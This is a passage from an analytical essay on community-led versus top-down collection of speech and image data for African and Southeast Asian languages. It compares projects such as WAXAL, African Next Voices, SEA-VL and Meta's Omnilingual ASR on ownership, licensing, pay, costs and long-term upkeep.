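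Money and quotas didn't bring in many older people either. The Kenyan team wanted each of five age groups to make up at least 15% of speakers, so at least 45% would have been 40 or over. About 9% of the speakers whose age it recorded were over 40. In South Africa, three of the seven languages have no recordings by anyone aged 60 or over.

*Dealing with the Hard Facts of Low-Resource African NLP* (2025) describes a related collection in Mali, a Bambara dataset of about 423 hours of speech from 512 speakers in and around Bamako, the capital. The researchers deliberately limited the variety of accents to make the data easier to train on. This is a reasonable way to build a first speech recogniser, but the recogniser may work less well for people elsewhere in the country.

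### WAXAL and the question of ownership

Google's WAXAL gave African organisations a similar role. Diack and colleagues report that five partners, including Makerere University and the University of Ghana, led the collection between January 2021 and March 2024, with technical support from Google. Speakers described pictures covering at least 50 topics chosen to suit local culture. The paper puts the total at more than 14,100 hours in 27 languages. Google's *Introducing WAXAL* gives earlier, smaller totals of 11,000 hours and 21 languages.

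| Project | Who set the task | Who was paid | Who holds the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Omnilingual ASR recordings | Meta, with questions that speakers could skip | Speakers, through contractors | Meta, which is releasing it publicly |
| African Next Voices, Kenya | Kenyan universities and their language teams | Speakers and almost all other workers, above the minimum wage | The project; others can download it after filling in a request form |
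| African Next Voices, South Africa | University of Pretoria; language teams wrote the spoken questions | Speakers, at rates that varied by language | The project; anyone can download it |
| WAXAL | Google and five African partners | Transcribers, well above the local hourly average | The partners own it; Google publishes it |

Diack and colleagues call WAXAL "community-owned", but universities and companies own it, not the speakers. Makerere University in Kampala is probably more accountable to Ugandans than a company in California, but a Luganda speaker who contributed an hour of recordings has no evident way to influence what Makerere does with them. None of these projects gives ordinary speakers as much authority as Masakhane's researchers have over their own work.

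WAXAL's public licence, CC BY, also weakens the partners' ownership, and both African Next Voices datasets use it too. The Kenyan team forbids surveillance and the South African team forbids voice cloning, but Marivate and colleagues say CC BY doesn't allow extra restrictions. They say they chose it because they wanted openness, and that their choice shows how poorly standard licences suit African data. Marivate co-founded Lelapa AI, which designed the Esethu licence, so he takes this problem seriously. The choice of CC BY suggests that even researchers who favour community licences may use a standard one for a large public release.

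### What an hour of speech costs

Digital Watch's *New project expands AI access for African languages* puts the Gates Foundation's grant for African Next Voices at $2.2 million, which works out at about $244 for each of the 9,000 hours. The true cost was probably higher, because the grant figure leaves out Meta's contribution.

The Kenyan pay rates show where some of the money goes. Speakers earned 2,000 shillings for each hour of recordings that passed the checks, transcribers 5,000 an hour and transcription reviewers 3,500. If all three rates are for an hour of audio, an hour of transcribed speech costs

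2,000 + 5,000 + 3,500 = 10,500 shillings

or about $81. The other two thirds of the $244 would have to cover software, travel, mobilisers, staff and everything else, though costs in Nigeria and South Africa may differ. The speaker gets less than a fifth of the $81.

Speakers also earn less than $16 for each hour they record, because that rate applies only to accepted audio. In trials, an hour of raw audio contained about 350 read sentences, but people had to read 800 to 1,000 to produce an accepted hour. At that rate, they would earn about $5.60 to $7 for each hour of raw audio, which is still more than many data workers earn.

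Transcription takes the largest share of the $81, and projects that can't afford it end up with much less useful recordings. WAXAL has transcripts for only about 2,340 of its hours of speech. At the Kenyan rates, transcribing and reviewing the remaining 11,760 hours would cost around $770,000. Developers can make some use of untranscribed speech, but they need transcripts to train a recogniser directly or measure its errors.

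Volunteers sometimes fill such gaps. Olufemi and colleagues asked native speakers to review the output of speech recognisers trained on WAXAL. They did not pay the reviewers, but offered co-authorship to those who did enough. This works for a short research project, but it would be hard to find volunteers for thousands of hours of transcription, which is slow and dull.

These costs are small for a company like Google or Meta, but most community groups depend on grants. Funders can consider even modest pay expensive, as Tattle learned from its bid. The South African team could collect 3,000 hours of speech but not make full use of them, because it lacked the computing power to train its own models for longer.

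### Fading effort and long-term upkeep

Volunteer projects also lose momentum. Cahyawijaya and colleagues observe that organisers often manage them actively only in the early stages, after which enthusiasm fades. SEA-VL tried to sustain interest by offering co-authorship to anyone who earned 200 points, the equivalent of 100 photographs from Singapore or 50 from Laos.

The incentive didn't make participation even across countries. SEA-VL accepted 3,242 images relevant to Indonesia, but only 157 for Laos and 12 for Timor-Leste. It accepted 1,542 for Singapore, which has 6 million people, and 541 for Vietnam, which has 100 million. Cahyawijaya and colleagues think the organisers' existing connections contributed to the imbalance. They suggest having representatives in each country, but say this would take a lot of money and staff.

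Checking rights becomes harder as a project grows. SEA-VL reduced the problem by accepting only photographs that contributors owned, but reviewers still had to look for images that might have come from the internet or an AI generator. They also had to send back photographs with visible faces or number plates. Projects that filter images from the web avoid this work mainly because they don't ask the photographers for permission.

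In *Building Better Datasets*, Orr and Crawford (2024) show that well-known dataset projects have many of the same problems. They interviewed 18 dataset creators in 2022, mostly from universities and all in the United States, Europe or Australia. Several admitted that they hadn't curated their data properly because it took so much human labour. One team filmed people assembling IKEA furniture and wanted more women to take part, but ran out of resources when only a quarter of participants were women. Existing software then tracked women's movements less accurately than men's.

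The creators also said they lost control of copies after release, and they had no standard way to retire an outdated dataset. One creator of YFCC, a collection of Flickr photographs that others used to build a facial recognition dataset, said, "This is staying there forever," and regretted treating privacy only as a legal matter.

Orr and Crawford chose interviewees mainly for their widely cited datasets, so the interviews aren't evidence about community-led projects in particular. But they suggest that upkeep is a general weakness of academic data work, which researchers often consider less prestigious than building models. Upkeep is even harder for a volunteer group with no permanent staff, because the person who answers deletion requests may leave when the grant ends.

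Web-based datasets also lose data over time. COYO and LAION consist of links to pictures, and SEA-VL found that about 40% of the links no longer worked. The filter can at least search for replacements automatically, whereas a community project has to find its contributors again.

### What top-down work does better

Top-down projects have an advantage when a dataset needs a fixed amount of similar work in many places. Meta's contractors collected an average of nearly ten hours of speech in each of 348 languages, many of which had no group able to organise its own collection. If a speaker dropped out, a contractor could look for another or ask the remaining speakers to record more. A community project has less freedom to replace people, because its members are supposed to be in charge.

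Pay makes a large difference to volume. Marivate and colleagues count nine hours of speech from 28 people in Common Voice's data for six South African languages. Their own paid project collected about 3,000 hours from 2,353 people in seven languages. Many of those people might have volunteered if asked, so the gap partly reflects organised recruitment.

Volunteers can produce large datasets in some languages, as they did for Common Voice in Kinyarwanda. Meta's support for a Common Voice fund also helped more than 170 new language communities join. The fund contributed 1,940 hours to Meta's training data, or about 11 hours a language, which is similar to what Meta's contractors collected. A funder can therefore get comparable breadth by supporting communities, at least where people are ready to organise.

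Central teams are also good at technical checks. The Kenyan app measured background noise before it let anyone submit a recording, and trained reviewers then rejected between 6% and 17% of spontaneous speech, mostly for poor sound. Checking sound quality requires no cultural judgement, so a community loses little by leaving it to engineers.

Local judgement about content is hard to replace with money or engineering. The Kenyan team asked native speakers which health topics were taboo before writing questions about them, and the South African teams kept control of the wording. Both projects managed this while collecting thousands of hours of data because each language had its own small team. Adding a language meant adding a team, not giving the same few people more to judge.
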